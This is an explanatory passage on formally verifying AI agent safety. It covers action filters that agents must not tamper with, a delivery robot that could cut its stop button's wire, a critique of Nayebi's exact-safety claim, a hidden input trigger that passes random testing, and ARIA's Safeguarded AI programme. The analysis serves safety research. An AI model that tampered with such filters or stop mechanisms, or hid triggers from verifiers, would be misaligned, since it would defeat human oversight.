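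A more practical approach is to check an agent's actions instead of its program. Jilk describes a separate component that examines each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rules. Engineers need to verify this component only once, even if the agent keeps learning. Baheri and Wei's filter works the same way, so their certificate still holds if the agent rewrites itself.

The component has to cover the agent's successors too. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same component, but this limits successors to the same kinds of input and output. He also isn't sure that a program could always determine whether an action installs the component properly. In addition, the agent must be unable to tamper with the component.

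The delivery robot's verifier can treat a software update cautiously by assuming the new program may do anything the hardware allows. If the robot could still reach the stop button's wire, the check fails, and the designer has to forbid updates or fit a button that stops the robot when the wire is cut.

### Is exact safety over a finite horizon easy to check?

Nayebi responds to the impossibility result by limiting the number of steps. He claims that a verifier can then determine, for any agent, whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero, and can do so in randomised polynomial time. This means the verifier may use random numbers and make occasional errors, but its running time must not grow faster than some fixed power of the length of the agent's program. The paper's 2026 version repeats the claim.

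A small construction shows why the claim is almost certainly false. Take a logical formula with variables that can be true or false, such as

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y).

We can build an agent that sets each variable by tossing a coin, checks whether the values make the formula true, and cuts its wire only if they do. This formula is true only when x and y are both true, so the agent misbehaves with probability 1/4. If we add the condition "and (not x or not y)", no values make the formula true, and the probability is 0.

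For a formula with k variables, the agent needs only k coin tosses and a quick calculation, so it fits within a short horizon. Its risk is exactly zero if and only if no values satisfy the formula. A method that decides exact safety for every agent could therefore also decide whether a given formula is impossible to satisfy. That problem is coNP-complete, so deciding exact safety is coNP-hard. An efficient randomised method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, such as finding a delivery route shorter than a given length. Hardly any computer scientists believe such a method exists.

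This is consistent with the marking procedure being efficient, because its running time depends on the number of states, and a program can describe a model with exponentially more states than the program has lines. The exact check is fast for a model that fits in a table, but not for every model that a short program can describe.

#### The appendix

Nayebi's proof in the appendix explains the discrepancy. The verifier simulates the agent many times, records whether the agent misbehaved in each run, and adds random noise to each result to protect private data. It then averages the noisy results and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

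An agent that misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs would have an average near 0.1, below the threshold of 1/4, so this test would declare it safe. That verdict would be wrong, because the proposition defines safety as zero risk, and running more simulations would only make the wrong verdict more certain. The appendix also guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true risk, so an agent with a risk of 0.7 could have an average of 0.2 and pass.

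The method works if we assume that every agent is either perfectly safe or misbehaves with probability at least μ. If μ is 1 per cent and there is no noise, about 300 simulations without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the agent is safe. With as much noise as Nayebi uses at its weakest privacy setting, the verifier needs over 200,000. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to 1/μ without noise and 1/μ² with it. Without this assumption about agents, the verifier can still conclude that the risk is probably below μ, but not that it is zero.

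A tiny risk of misbehaviour can become a large one if an attacker controls the agent's inputs. If just one combination of 100 coin tosses satisfies the formula, the agent misbehaves about once in 10³⁰ runs. If the agent instead reads the 100 values from a message, random messages would almost never trigger the misbehaviour in testing, but an attacker who knows the right values can trigger it every time. The simulations are reliable only if real inputs come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, which is again an assumption about the environment.

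Nayebi also claims that the developer can prove safety without revealing the network's weights. In the appendix's protocol, however, the developer sends the verifier nothing, and the verifier runs the whole test alone, which requires the agent's program or some other way to run the agent. Keeping the weights secret would require a different protocol.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues depends on a world model, so the problem of missing variables applies directly to it. They respond that other safety methods also rely on assumptions about the world, but without stating them explicitly.

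In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof guarantees something about the physical world only as far as its symbols describe that world accurately. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he argues that an accurate description would have to include human biology in more detail than anyone can model or measure. Jilk made the related argument in 2016 that people care about the consequences of an agent's actions, which neither they nor the agent can predict well enough to derive a complete list of permitted actions. He wanted researchers to stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI.

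The examples of Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a safety proof can work with a model that leaves much out. A verifier can prove that a DNA synthesiser will refuse every sequence on a list without modelling how a disease spreads. The proof needs a model of the machine, which is much simpler than a model of the human body. Likewise, proving that a kill switch works requires a model of the switch and its power supply, but not of everything the AI might do. Where nobody knows what will happen, a deliberately pessimistic model can allow every outcome.

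This reply works for a limited property of a limited device, but it doesn't fully answer Dickson's objection. Someone still has to decide which sequences belong on the list, and that does depend on biology. An attacker may also use a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, or a machine without the restriction. Pessimistic models have a drawback too, because an agent that must be safe under every conceivable outcome may not be allowed to do anything useful. The monitored car that kept losing the car in front shows that this can happen even in a simple simulation.

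Both sides can accept the *Singapore Consensus* view that a verified guarantee depends on its assumptions. They disagree mainly about how much of the danger from advanced AI comes through channels narrow enough to model. The weather example supports the critics when an agent can observe more than its modeller anticipated, as most agents with a camera or internet access can. The supporters have the stronger case when hardware or a filter restricts what the agent can do, because a missing variable then matters only if it affects that restriction.

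Proofs have become easier to produce, which hasn't settled this disagreement but has changed the largest programme in the area. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs this programme, called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple led at first. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised statement of the programme's aims, that the original plan from early 2024 was to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical domains. The plan included funding specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools.

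ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that expanding the tools would now achieve more than building special systems to use them. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the core mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, with a new emphasis on applying it. ARIA plans to turn the tools into open infrastructure, and they will probably be applied first in cybersecurity and microelectronics. While its call is open, ARIA accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, but it expects to fund only a few projects and may fund none in some rounds.

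ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that the original goal was impossible. The likely first applications, however, are well suited to proof. Programs and circuit designs are already formal objects, so a verifier can take much of the decision model directly from what engineers are building. There is no ready-made formal description of a delivery robot's overseer or of the weather.
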